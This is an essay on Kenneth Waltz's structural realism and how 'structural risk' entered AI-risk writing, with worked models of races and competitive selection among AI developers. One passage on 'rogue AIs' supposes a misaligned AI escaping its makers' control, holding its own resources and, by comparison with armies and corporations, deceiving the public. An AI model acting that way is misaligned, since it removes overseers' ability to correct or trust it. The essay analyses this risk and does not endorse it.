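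Wendt's position is easier to accept than to test, because if agents and structures are always making each other, it is hard to say how much either contributes to a given event. In practice a scholar usually has to hold one fixed while studying the other, which is close to what Waltz did with states. Critics doubt that agents and structures can be separated so neatly. *Systems, levels, and structural theory* (2019) disputes Jervis's description of Waltz's theory as the most truly systemic in the field. It argues that by defining a system as a structure plus interacting units, Waltz gave up the idea of a whole made of related parts and produced an analytic theory, the kind he had set out to replace.

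## What Waltz meant by structure

Critics may find Waltz's idea of a system too thin, but he did define structure precisely, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). A structure is the arrangement of the units in a system, and it has three parts:

1. the ordering principle, or whether anybody has authority to command the rest;
2. the functions of the units, or whether they do different jobs;
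3. the distribution of capabilities, or how strong each unit is compared with the others.

The list omits whether governments are democratic, what their leaders believe, how they get on and who is allied with whom. Waltz wanted what he called a "positional picture", which shows where the units stand, not what they are like. The phrase appears in *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity* (Ruggie, 1983), a long review of Waltz's book by the American political scientist John Ruggie. The review contains one of the clearest summaries of Waltz's definition and a well-known attack on it.

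### The three parts

The ordering principle among states is anarchy. Waltz contrasted this with hierarchy, the kind of order found inside France, where parliament has a right to command and citizens have a duty to obey. A strong state can often get its way with a weak one, but it has power without authority, so the system stays anarchic.

Functions matter a great deal in a hierarchy. A winemaker near Bordeaux doesn't have to grow wheat or hire soldiers to guard his vines, because other people do these things and the state regulates their dealings with him. A country that relies on another for food or defence takes a bigger risk, since nobody will make the supplier keep supplying. Self-help therefore pushes every state to try to do all the same jobs, from collecting taxes to guarding borders. Denmark has much less power to do some of them than the United States, but that is a difference in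 capabilities. As long as anarchy lasts, states don't differ in their functions, so Waltz dropped this second part of structure from his description of international politics.

Some states are exceptions, such as Iceland, which has no army and relies on its NATO allies. But Waltz was describing a tendency, and he was mainly interested in the great powers, none of which has handed its defence to another state.

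The third part, the distribution of capabilities, describes all the states together, even though each has its own army and economy. Similarly, whether a woman is the tallest person in a room depends on who else is there as well as on her height. In practice, Waltz counted great powers, not alliances. A system with two great powers is bipolar, and one with more than two is multipolar. Europe in 1914 was multipolar even though it had two armed camps, because each camp contained several great powers.

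Without the second part, an international structure can change only if hierarchy replaces anarchy or the number of great powers changes. The table applies this rule to some examples.

| Event | Change of structure? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One great power declines and another replaces it | No | The number stays the same |
| The great powers form two opposing alliances | No | Each is still a separate power |
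| Every state becomes a democracy | No | No state gains authority over the others |
| The Second World War leaves two great powers | Yes | The number falls |
| A world government takes control of all armies | Yes | Anarchy ends |

Structural changes are rare. Waltz held in 1979 that the modern state system had always been anarchic and had changed structure only once, when the Second World War made it bipolar after three centuries of multipolarity. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 ended the bipolar period.

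### Markets and firms

The idea that position creates pressure came from economics. Nobody designs a market. Farmers each bring wheat to town to make money, and together they produce a price that none of them chose. A farmer who plants more to earn more may find that his neighbours have done the same and that the fall in price has left them all poorer. Waltz thought that states, each looking after itself, create an international system in much the same way, and that the system then constrains them all.

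An economist can work out much about these pressures without knowing anything about the farmers. Suppose several people sell water from springs that cost nothing to run, and the town will buy 100 − *p* bottles a day at a price of *p* cents. A single seller earns most by charging 50 cents and selling 50 bottles. If there are *n* sellers, and each brings the quantity that earns him the most given what the others bring, the price settles at 100/(*n* + 1) cents. That is about 33 cents with two sellers, 20 with four and 1 with ninety-nine. To show that the price falls as the number of sellers rises, we need to assume only that each seller wants money. We don't need to know about their characters or their bookkeeping.

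Waltz's theory has the same form. He assumed that states want to survive, counted the great powers, and tried to infer the pressures they would face.

The water sellers also show where this method runs out. Two sellers who trusted each other could agree to bring 25 bottles each and keep the price at 50 cents. Two who kept undercutting each other could drive it down to almost nothing. To find out which will happen, the economist has to learn something about the sellers. (Ninety-nine of them would find an agreement much harder to keep.)

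In *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* (1996), Waltz named oligopoly, a market with a few large firms, as his model. He contrasted it with perfect competition, in which a firm must do what the market requires or fail. Two economists had shown independently in 1933 that nobody can predict with certainty how a few large firms will behave, and Waltz wrote that their discovery created the need for theories of the firm. This is awkward for his analogy between markets and world politics, because the great powers have always been few. World politics therefore most resembles the kind of market in which economists most need to look inside the firm.

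### Pressures and responses

Waltz accepted that his theory describes the pressures on states but cannot predict how they will respond. Explaining why states in similar positions sometimes act differently requires a theory of foreign policy, which he did not offer.

In 1935 Germany was rearming, and Britain was under plain pressure to do the same. But Waltz recalls in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that Stanley Baldwin, the prime minister, said his party would have lost the next election if he had called for rearmament. Waltz's theory covers the pressure, which came from Britain's position, but not the delay, which came from domestic politics. Neoclassical realists later tried to add domestic politics to the theory. Waltz also left the outbreak of any particular war to other causes, as he had in 1959.

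In 1996 Waltz conceded that a theory of international politics can explain a state's behaviour only when outside pressures outweigh its internal disposition, "which seldom happens". The political scientist Colin Elman had placed him among neorealists who refuse to include domestic factors in their analysis. Waltz replied that no such neorealists existed. An analysis of foreign policy should use all the relevant information, he argued, but a theory has to leave most of it out.

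That limited scope makes the theory difficult to test. Structure is used to explain why a state arms or finds allies in response to a rising power, while domestic politics is used to explain why a state does nothing. Ruggie points out that the theory predicts only that states will try to balance one another's power, not that they will succeed. Evidence that states in similar positions behaved differently for decades at a time could still count against Waltz.

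### Medieval Europe and the problem of change

Waltz set out to explain continuity, which he saw almost everywhere in international politics. Ruggie thought Waltz had partly built that continuity into his premises.

Ruggie's evidence was medieval Europe. It had no central ruler, since neither the pope nor the emperor could fill that role, and Waltz himself called it anarchic. Yet it was very unlike the world of modern states. Ruggie borrows an example from the historian Joseph Strayer, in which a king of France sends three letters on the same day. One goes to the count of Flanders, his unruly vassal. Another goes to the count of Luxembourg, a prince of the Empire who also receives a regular pension from the French king as a kind of fief. The last goes to the king of Sicily, who rules his own state and is also a prince of the French royal house. It is hard to say which of these letters is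 foreign policy, because rulers held overlapping rights over the same land and people. For a long time, the distinction between domestic and foreign affairs meant little.

Under Waltz's definition, the shift from the medieval world to the modern one hardly counts as a change of structure. The ordering principle was anarchy before and after, and Ruggie thought it made no sense to attribute so deep a change to a new distribution of strength. He found the change in the part of the definition that Waltz had dropped, the "differentiation" of units. Waltz took this to mean that units do different jobs, but Ruggie took it to mean the principle that separates one unit from another. Medieval rulers held overlapping rights that came with obligations. A modern state is sovereign, meaning it claims exclusive authority inside its borders, much as a private owner may keep other people off his land. If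 Ruggie is right, differentiation never drops out of the definition, and the arrival of sovereignty was a change of structure.

Ruggie also asked where such changes come from. The sociologist Émile Durkheim had argued that societies change with their "dynamic density", meaning the quantity, speed and variety of the interactions within them. Ruggie illustrated the idea with a history of Europe by the economists Douglass North and Robert Thomas. In their account, population growth reduced the returns from land, migration widened markets, and rulers seeking revenue reorganised property and government. Waltz would assign all of this to the units and leave it out of his theory, although changes in structure can come only from the units. In Ruggie's words, the theory therefore has "only a reproductive logic, but no transformational logic", meaning that it can explain how a system continues but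 not how it turns into another. Ruggie argued that Waltz had not justified his expectation of continuity, but did not claim that it was wrong.

Waltz answered his critics in "Reflections on *Theory of International Politics*" (1986), the closing chapter of Keohane's collection *Neorealism and Its Critics*, which also reprints Ruggie's essay. In 1988 he summarized his general position, writing that an approach that allows for causes in the units as well as in the structure can handle both change and continuity. He was also wary of critics who wanted to add whatever he had left out. He told Elman in 1996 that a theory is not a collection of variables, and that anyone who adds something has to show how it fits with the rest.

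This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that Waltz ignored change, because a historian can combine his theory with an account of trade or technology. It is a weaker answer to the objection about medieval Europe. A defender could say that the theory was always about states, which medieval Europe lacked in the modern sense, but this would concede Ruggie's point by making the theory depend on sovereignty, which the definition of structure doesn't mention. It would also narrow the theory's range, whereas Waltz liked to observe that petty principalities and even street gangs fight wars.

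Despite this dispute, scholars of international relations still largely take Waltz's three-part definition of structure for granted, according to *The Tripartite Conception of Structure* (Donnelly 2023). Donnelly argues that the definition is neither accurate nor fruitful.

### Nuclear weapons

A new technology can change how states trade, spy and fight within a few years without changing what Waltz called structure. In his 2000 article, Waltz distinguished changes *of* the system, which alter its structure, from changes *in* the system, which do not. He classed new means of transport, communication and warfare as changes in the system and located them at the level of the units. He thought nuclear weapons were the greatest such change in modern history, and perhaps in all of history. They transformed how some states protect themselves, but they gave no state authority over the others, so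 the system remained anarchic.

A unit-level change can therefore have enormous effects. In 1988 Waltz judged that the probability of a major war among states with nuclear weapons was close to zero. He reasoned that with conventional weapons, a country's safety depends on how its forces compare with its rivals', and it can sensibly attack if it thinks it will probably win. With nuclear weapons, it would have to be sure of escaping retaliation, because the mere possibility of losing several cities is enough to deter it. Once a state can strike back after a surprise attack, more nuclear weapons add nothing to its safety. "A unit-level change has dramatically reduced a structural effect", he concluded. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building more anyway, which Waltz thought could be explained only by causes inside the two countries.

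His label fits this argument rather badly. The ability to strike back is not something a state simply owns, like a rifle, because it depends on whether the enemy can destroy its missiles first. It is a relation between states, and Waltz had treated the distribution of capabilities as structural because it, too, depends on how states compare. He could reply that only the number of great powers counts, and that nuclear weapons did not change it. That would keep the definition consistent. But it would also mean that one of the two things he credited with keeping the peace between the superpowers falls outside his account of structure. (The other was bipolarity.)

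### What AI would have to change

Waltz's treatment of nuclear weapons applies fairly directly to AI. Armies may use AI to choose targets, and intelligence agencies may use it to break into foreign networks, without changing structure as he defined it. Even if AI made war between great powers far more or less likely, it could still be a unit-level change. AI would change the structure only if it altered the number of great powers or let one actor end anarchy.

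AI could raise or lower the number of great powers. Mearsheimer counts three today: the United States, China and Russia. If AI gave the United States such an economic and military lead that it no longer had to plan around the other two, only one would be left. If China overtook the United States and both remained great powers, the structure would stay the same, even if the world felt very different to Americans. AI might also help a new great power to emerge, but forecasts of this kind have a poor record. In 1979 Waltz thought that only a united Europe was a candidate to join the two superpowers in the foreseeable future, and he did not rate its chances highly. By Mearsheimer's count, China has since become a great power instead.

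Ending anarchy would take much more than becoming the strongest state. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but this did not make it a world government. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before it had a bomb. To end anarchy, a state that used superintelligence to dominate the others would have to make and enforce rules for them, as a government does for its citizens. Waltz's definition of anarchy also refers to *legitimate* force. A conqueror might disarm every rival long before anyone accepted its right to rule, and the definition does not specify when in that process anarchy would end.

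A follower of Waltz could recognise either change once it had happened. Predicting it would be harder because the causes would lie in laboratories, chip factories and government budgets, which Waltz's theory leaves out, much as it left out the markets and population growth that interested Ruggie.

In Waltz's terms, AI companies under the same government are in a hierarchy rather than anarchy, however fiercely they compete. This affects how far they can safely depend on each other. Anthropic rents computing power from Google, a direct rival, and it can do so partly because a court would enforce the contract. A state would be reckless to rent its missiles from an enemy, because no government above them both could enforce the deal. Waltz's market analogy is consistent with this difference, because he took from economics the idea that competitors put pressure on one another, and that can happen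 with or without a government.

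## How "structural" entered the vocabulary of AI risk

Writers on AI risk rarely use "structure" in Waltz's narrow sense. The word seems to have reached most of them through Zwetsloot and Dafoe's February 2019 article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) credits the article with introducing the idea, and AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course for newcomers, later included the article in its readings.

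### What accidents and misuse leave out

In 2019 analysts usually divided the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, when a person abuses a system or a system malfunctions. Remedies then focus on that step, with ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for offenders. But the chain of causes is often much longer, and governments could intervene earlier in it. Some scholars think, for example, that railway timetables helped cause the First World War by forcing governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, although the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them.

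Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the perspectives by asking whether the harm would have been much less likely if a single agent had behaved differently. On the structural view, the answer is often no. They compare such harms to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

Suppose twenty hikers cross a slope, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of starting an avalanche. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 98.8 per cent. Persuading one hiker to stay home lowers it only to 98.6 per cent. On a gentler slope, where each hiker had a 2 per cent chance, the chance with all twenty hikers would be 33 per cent.

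Changing any one hiker's behaviour leaves the danger in place because there are so many hikers, not because they compete with one another. In a race between two countries, if each hurries only because the other does, restraint by one might slow both, so a single agent could make a large difference even though rivalry causes the whole problem. Clarke and Whittlestone define structural factors as incentives, but they explain the avalanche by the number of people who might set it off. Problems caused by numbers and by rivalry can need different remedies. A fence may be enough to keep casual hikers off a slope, but rivals with a strong reason to cross will look for a way round it.

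### Two directions of influence

AI can change the situation that decision-makers face. The main example in the 2019 article is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. AI might help a state collect and process enough data to find missiles and submarines that its rivals had thought safe. A government that feared losing these weapons would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims were defensive. This could lead to war even if no autonomous weapons were used. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario is.

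They saw similar effects elsewhere, which could cause harm without an accident or malicious intent. If AI helps hackers more than it helps defenders, states have more reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis starts. If it gives big companies an increasing advantage over small ones, markets may turn into monopolies. Cheaper ways of collecting and selling data may erode privacy.

Existing pressures also affect how people build and use AI, as they did at Uber. Domestic regulators can relieve those pressures, but they often lack money and expertise. An international scheme would face the same obstacle, and there is no authority above states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended work on shared norms and institutions and wanted historians and social scientists to join the engineers. They pointed out that rivals had limited dangerous technologies before, through the Anti-Ballistic Missile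 Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

### How much of this comes from Waltz?

The absence of an international authority is what Waltz calls anarchy, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article mentions neither Waltz nor anarchy. They explain that they call their perspective structural because it concerns what social scientists call "structure", in contrast to "agency". That contrast comes from general social theory, and Wendt brought it into the study of international politics in 1987.

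Dafoe's later work is closer to international relations. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, has a section titled "Governance and Anarchy", which describes great powers as living under anarchy and attributes this view to scholars of international relations. The chapter does not cite Waltz, but it also discusses the security dilemma without citing Herz or Jervis. Dafoe evidently regarded these ideas as common knowledge, so the missing citation is only weak evidence that Waltz did not influence him.

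Circumstantial evidence suggests otherwise, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe had very likely both read Waltz. In 2019 Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Dafoe had done research on the liberal peace and on honour as a motive for war. Dafoe had also been developing a theory since 2015 in which military and economic competition constrain technological change, and the 2022 chapter lists his forthcoming paper "Anarchy as Architect".

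The influence of the wider literature on anarchy is therefore well documented, but Waltz's own influence is only a reasonable guess. Jervis may have been a more direct influence. The 2019 article refers to a "cybersecurity dilemma", a term adapted from the security dilemma. It also recommends asking, among other questions, whether a new technology makes defensive moves hard to tell from offensive ones, a question Jervis made central in 1978.

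Slides from a talk that Dafoe gave in 2019 count against a close descent from Waltz. There Dafoe (2019), in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, lists eight "structural sources of risk":

- diffuse harms and benefits
- high uncertainty
- a fast-moving problem
- irreversible achievements
- unclear responsibility
- dual-use technology that is broadly available
- highly technical subject matter
- competitive incentives

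Only the last of these resembles anything in Waltz's theory, and most of the others describe the technology. Earlier in the same talk, Dafoe had used the same list under the heading "Governance Properties of AI", so "structural" apparently meant little more than whatever makes AI hard to govern. By 2022 he was using "structural risk" more narrowly, applying it to races in which competitors cut corners on safety, and then to any contest in which people give up something they value for an advantage.

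### Other possible roots

Much of the argument could have come from economics without realism. In the 2022 chapter, Dafoe relies on the concept of an externality, a side effect of one party's actions on others. A company that skips a month of safety tests keeps the profit from releasing its product a month early, but if the product fails, some of the harm falls on strangers. An economist can explain the temptation to skip the tests without mentioning anarchy. Dafoe also used a model from auction theory to estimate how much danger two racing leaders would tolerate. Waltz had borrowed from economics too, which may explain some of the resemblance between the two men's arguments.

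Another possible source is system safety, the branch of engineering that traces failures to the design and management of a whole system. Scott Emmons suggested it in a comment on Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Emmons asked where "structural" came from, since the related work he knew used "systemic". Another commenter pointed him to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 article. The article does not mention system safety, so for now there is a resemblance but no documented influence.

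Later writers instead explained structural risk through research on complex systems, in which connected and adaptable parts interact to produce behaviour that is hard to predict from the parts themselves. Pilditch (2024) takes this approach in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, while still citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Kilian (2024) does the same in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, and his long reference list also omits Waltz.

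### Applying the three images to AI

Waltz's images still make a useful checklist, whatever their part in the history of the word.

| Image | Cause of war | Counterpart in AI | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Human nature | Malicious users, careless engineers | Training, vetting, punishment |
| Second | The make-up of states | Badly run companies or governments | Audits, internal reform |
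| Third | Anarchy | Competition between developers or states | Common rules, treaties |

Accidents and misuse, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe them, belong to Waltz's first image because both concern somebody's motives or competence. Their article has no separate place for the second image. They count both career pressure inside a company and pressure from the market as structural, whereas Waltz would have kept the two apart.

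Another scheme for catastrophic risks has four headings, each with its own type of cause: malicious use (intentional), AI races (environmental), organisational failures (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). Malicious use, organisational failures and races correspond fairly well to the first, second and third images. The scheme treats all four as proximate causes, which is odd for races because they mostly do their damage through other causes. For example, a company in a hurry might neglect security and lose a model to thieves, who then use it to attack somebody.

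The fourth heading, rogue AIs, has no counterpart in Waltz. A misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, could be treated as a version of the first image with machine nature in place of human nature, except that Waltz objected to explanations based on human nature because it stays the same, and a developer can train two models with different dispositions in a single year. Dafoe compares controlling AI to the old difficulty of controlling armies and corporations, which sometimes stage coups or deceive the public. That would put the problem in the second image, and the comparison works while the AI is under someone's authority. An AI that escaped control and held its own resources would be a new kind of unit. Waltz assumed that his units were states that wanted to survive, so his conclusions may not hold for anything else.

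Waltz's images also fit badly when technology changes the situation itself. For Zwetsloot and Dafoe, AI alters structure if it makes missiles vulnerable or makes a contest look like winner-take-all. Neither would be a structural change by Waltz's definition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's usage suits the study of technology better, but Waltz fixed in advance a very short list of what counts as structure. With eight or more sources of structural risk, it is easy to find one behind any disaster afterward.

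### The Uber crash in three images

A first-image explanation of the crash of Uber's test car would naturally start with the engineers who switched off its emergency brake. Clarke and Whittlestone wrote that the crash could be "well-described" as an accident, since there was some incompetence. Krueger objected in a comment that he found it hard to believe the engineers had not realised the car would be less safe. He thought they had put looking good ahead of safety, perhaps telling themselves that it would make little difference or that their livelihoods left them no choice. Another comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post lists the legal grades of blame between intent and pure accident. A person is reckless if he knows there is a chance of harm, and negligent if he should have known, so on Krueger's account the engineers were probably reckless.

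A second-image explanation focuses on how the company was organized. Uber's self-driving unit was reportedly under threat, so the people who decided how the car would brake had jobs that depended on how smoothly it drove. Uber could have given that decision to safety staff whose jobs did not depend on the unit. The company had in effect made one person its last safeguard, a human safety driver who failed to brake in time.

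A third-image analysis focuses on the market. Dafoe cites Uber's attempt to catch up in self-driving as an example of a commercial race that appears to have led a firm to take excessive risks.

By Waltz's own standard for a cause, if every company testing self-driving cars faced the same competition, then competition cannot explain why Uber in particular disabled the brake, and the trouble inside the company explains it better. A structuralist could reply that Uber was in a different position because it was behind, and a firm that is behind may have more to gain from a gamble. To settle this, we would need to know whether other companies that had fallen behind took similar risks, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not make that comparison.

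It is also unclear whether the crash passes Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of changing one agent. If one engineer had refused to disable the brake, a manager could have asked another. But a chief executive acting alone might well have prevented the death by promising to keep the unit open or by insisting on the brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that more engineers, or more capable ones, might have helped.

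American authorities had the legal power to make Uber keep the car's automatic braking on, so anarchy played no part in the case. It is good evidence that competition can make people careless, but poor evidence about what happens when nobody has the power to stop them.

### Later classifications

Kilian extends the 2019 scheme by sorting structural risks into three classes. *Antecedent structural causes* are pressures that come before the harmful use of an AI system, such as a race that leads a company to release a model without testing it properly. *Antecedent AI system causes* begin with the technology, as when social media recommendation algorithms change what people believe and how they vote. These two classes roughly match the two directions of influence that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described.

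Kilian adds *deleterious feedback loops*, in which an effect strengthens its own cause. For example, distrust of China helped persuade the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips. According to Kilian, the restrictions produced a black market and sped up China's efforts to make its own chips, which is likely to deepen the distrust. Ruggie had complained that Waltz could not explain how one system turns into another. Feedback loops at least begin to explain this, because what states do changes the conditions they later face.

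Kilian's scheme is very broad, however. He names trust, power and incentives as the driving forces and looks for them at every scale from the individual to the world. Nearly all political events involve at least one of the three. In a 2025 revision of the paper, he grants that structural risks are hard to disentangle and that it may be clearer to speak of a structural perspective.

*Systemic* risk, the term in the European Union's AI Act, differs from structural risk in that it refers to the extent of the harm, such as damage to public health, public security or society as a whole. A lone terrorist who used AI to design a virus could pose a systemic risk with no competition involved. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) adopts the EU's term and lists the types of risk separately from their sources, which helps avoid confusing a cause with a kind of harm.

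*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database compiled from earlier classifications, sorts risks by whose actions led to them, whether the actor intended the result, and when in a system's development they arise. These criteria fit an attack or a malfunction more easily than a race, where the danger comes from how several actors respond to one another, possibly without any of them intending it.

### A category or a perspective?

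Zwetsloot and Dafoe mostly wrote about a structural *perspective*, but near the end of their article they also wrote about "structural risks", as though these were a separate kind. In a 2020 essay on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, Dafoe titled a section "Misuse Risks, Accident Risks, Structural Risks". Many readers understandably concluded that each danger belonged in one of three categories.

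Clarke and Whittlestone, who credit a talk by Zwetsloot for many of their points, argue that structure is primarily a perspective. We can examine any risk, including accidents and misuse, for the incentives behind it. Suppose researchers publish a powerful language model because publication brings them prestige, and propagandists then use it to spread lies. This is misuse, but it also has a structural cause. Some dangers can arise without malice or incompetence. For example, capable, well-meaning companies might hand more and more decisions to AI to avoid losing business to rivals, until people controlled little that mattered.

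Clarke and Whittlestone argue that if structure is a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk is structural. Krueger nevertheless begins his post by asserting that the large majority of existential risk is structural, "Like climate change", and in the next line recommends their post as a good primer.

Krueger's main concern is responsibility. He argues that calling a disaster an accident suggests nobody could have foreseen it, and calling it misuse suggests a villain. He expects instead that ordinary, somewhat selfish people will take risks they should have recognised. Rohin Shah replied that "structural" lets people off more easily than "accident" does. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing, but a fault in the structure sounds like nobody's fault. Krueger thought this was a good point about rhetoric but still found "structural"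 the better description in many cases. A structural explanation is compatible with holding individuals responsible. In Waltz's example, weaker policing explains why robberies increase, but the robbers are still guilty.

Other commenters defended the old labels. Steven Byrnes wanted a way to tell newcomers that an AI might kill everyone without its operators intending it, because newcomers tend to assume that someone must intend the harm. Rob Bensinger feared that researchers who heard about "recklessness" would stop worrying because they don't feel reckless at work. But Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything. For example, two countries at war might each tell an AI to win, and everyone might die in the crossfire even though neither country misused its AI or lost control of it.

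Assigning each cause a share of the risk is difficult partly because the shares can add up to more than 100 per cent. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent. Without race pressure, it would be 2 per cent, because developers would have time to find the flaws in their systems. With a reliable technique for making AI safe, it would be 1 per cent even in a race. Ending the race would then remove 80 per cent of the risk, and the technique would remove 90 per cent. These add up to 170 per cent because most of the possible catastrophes require both a race and a flaw, so removing either one prevents them.

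Krueger's claim makes sense if it means that better incentives would eliminate most of the risk. On these invented figures he would be right, and so would an engineer who said that most of the risk was technical. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking instead how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures. In this example, the technique would reduce the risk slightly more than ending the race would, but a government choosing between them would also have to consider the cost of each and its chance of success.

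## Socialization and competitive selection

Knowing how race pressure acts on people makes it easier to relieve. A structure, in Waltz's sense, is only an arrangement of units, so it cannot direct behaviour itself. In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz argued that structure affects behaviour indirectly, through socialization and competitive selection. In socialization, actors come to behave alike because they influence, copy and put pressure on one another. In competitive selection, rivalry rewards some behaviour and punishes other behaviour, whatever the actors intend.

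### The quarrelling couple and the shoe shops

Waltz illustrated socialization with George and Martha, the married couple in Edward Albee's play *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?*, who spend a night insulting each other in front of their guests. Each responds to the other, and together they create a situation that neither can control alone, so studying only one of them would not explain the quarrel.

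Groups also change their members, often by ridiculing anyone who behaves oddly. Waltz thought this happened to revolutionary states, including Soviet Russia. Trotsky, the first Soviet foreign minister, expected to issue some proclamations to the peoples of the world and then shut the foreign ministry down. But by 1922 the Soviet government needed deals with other countries. It sent Georgy Chicherin, a well-dressed diplomat, to a conference in Genoa, and Lenin told him to avoid big words.

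Waltz illustrates selection with a man who plans to open a shoe shop and notices that shoe shops tend to cluster. Shops near other shoe shops attract more customers, so they prosper, while shops in bad places close. Clusters can therefore form even if the town has no law about where shoe shops may go and the owners have never read the economics of location. The owners may even have chosen their sites for foolish reasons.

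Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces this reasoning to the economists Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman. By the middle of the twentieth century, evidence was growing that managers did not make the careful calculations that economic theory attributed to them. The three replied that firms need not calculate, because those that happened to act profitably would survive. Enke compared the surviving firms to houseflies in a warm house on a cold night, which are no cleverer than the flies dying outside. Waltz cited none of the three, but Rendall considers their influence on him unmistakable.

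### Elimination, imitation and anticipation

Competition can make rivals alike in at least three ways. One is elimination, in which those who behave differently shrink or disappear, like the badly placed shoe shops. Another is imitation. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other major continental powers copied its military staff system. Britain and the United States did not, and Waltz's explanation was that they were outside the immediate arena of competition.

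The remaining route is anticipation, in which an actor works out what competition would do to it and changes its behaviour in advance. Many of Waltz's successors rely on this route, since they assume that states rationally pursue security. Rendall thinks they lost something valuable by giving up selection, which could explain why surviving states behave as if they were rational without giving any reason to expect that a particular state will be. The Melians' defiance of Athens is hard to reconcile with a theory of rational states, but it is consistent with Waltz's, since he expected only that imprudent states would suffer for their imprudence.

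The order of events helps to distinguish elimination, imitation and anticipation. In elimination, careful firms lose ground before the industry changes. In imitation, firms respond to a rival's visible success. In anticipation, a firm acts before careful firms have lost ground or a rival has succeeded, so its forecast may be wrong. Nobody may ever find out, because the firm has stopped the practice that would have tested the forecast.

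### A model of selection

Suppose that every AI developer is either careful or fast, and that none of them ever changes. Fast developers start with 10 per cent of the field, measured by revenue. They release products sooner, so in each period their revenue grows by 20 per cent relative to that of the careful ones. After *t* periods the ratio of fast to careful is

(10/90) × 1.2ᵗ

Fast developers have half the field when this ratio reaches 1, which requires 1.2ᵗ = 9, so *t* = ln 9 / ln 1.2, or about 12 periods.

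This can happen even if no careful developer fails. If careful developers grow by 10 per cent in each period, they are about three times their original size by the twelfth period, while their share falls from 90 per cent to roughly 50.

If a government made every developer test its models for as long as the careful ones already do, and this removed the whole growth advantage, the 1.2 in the formula would become 1 and the shares would stop changing. The table compares this rule with a weaker one that exempts half of the fast developers, perhaps because they work abroad.

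| Periods | Fast share, no rule | Fast share, rule for all from period 8 | Share of exempt developers, leaky rule from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 8 | 32% | 32% | 18% |
| 12 | 50% | 32% | 32% |
| 16 | 67% | 32% | 49% |
| 20 | 81% | 32% | 67% |

The rule that binds everybody stops selection but does not reverse it. To shrink the fast developers' share, the government would have to make fast development costly, for example with fines. The leaky rule initially covers 95 per cent of the field but delays the takeover by only about four periods. This is discouraging for international agreements, where one large country outside the rule may be enough to keep selection going.

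Imitation would speed up the shift toward fast development. If careful developers with 5 per cent of their group's revenue also switched to the fast approach in each period, fast developers would pass the halfway mark after six periods instead of twelve. A rule would still help, but only if the imitators noticed that haste no longer paid. Anticipation is harder to stop, because a developer that expects the rule to fail may hurry even while the rule is working.

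All these results depend on the assumption that haste gives developers a competitive advantage. If business customers preferred reliable models and careful developers grew faster as a result, the same selection process would spread careful practices.

### How far the biological analogy holds

Natural selection needs a lot of death. Of the states on the map in 1816, nearly half no longer exist, according to Fazal, in *State Death*. That sounds like fierce selection, but conquest has almost ceased to kill states since 1945. Fazal credits a norm against conquest that the United States has upheld, and she warns that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences changed. (Russia's invasion of Ukraine is an obvious test of the norm.)

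The earlier deaths don't fit Waltz's account very well either. Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were much more likely to die than others, while a state's power was only tenuously related to its survival. If location decides which states die, the states that died did not necessarily have worse policies. Rendall quotes John Setear, who asked whether Switzerland and Sweden really conducted their foreign policies so much better than Belgium and Norway, which Germany invaded in the Second World War.

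Edith Penrose raised a similar objection in economics in 1952. She pointed out that animals produce more young than can survive, but nothing makes firms appear in greater numbers than the market can support, so there is no reason to assume that only the best adapted firms will last.

Waltz replied that great powers are like the few large firms in a concentrated market, which seldom go bankrupt but still rise and fall. The states best suited to their environment will more often reach the top and stay there. Rendall calls this a good reply, but he points out that it changes what competition selects for, from survival to great-power status. States as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea survive, but very few states become great powers, and the habits that get them there may be quite different from those that keep a state safe.

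Sweden gave up competing as a great power after the seventeenth century and was fairly tranquil for the next three hundred years. Prussia kept competing and became the core of a powerful Germany, which tried twice to dominate Europe and ended up partitioned. During a crisis over Morocco in 1911, the German general Helmuth von Moltke the Younger complained that unless Germany took a stronger stand, it might as well make money in peace and "develop into ninnies". Sweden is the better model for a state that wants security, but men like Moltke had more influence on European history.

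Rendall compares the great powers to gamblers at the top table of a casino, who could have made a living more safely but could not have reached that table without staking a lot. The same could happen among firms. If 500 cautious firms each grow to a size of 150, and 500 gamblers each have a 5 per cent chance of reaching 1,000 and otherwise shrink to 20, the gamblers' average size will be 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 20 = 69, less than half that of the cautious firms. Yet about 25 gamblers will reach 1,000, making them the largest firms in the market. If only firms above 500 can shape the industry, all the firms that shape it will be gamblers.

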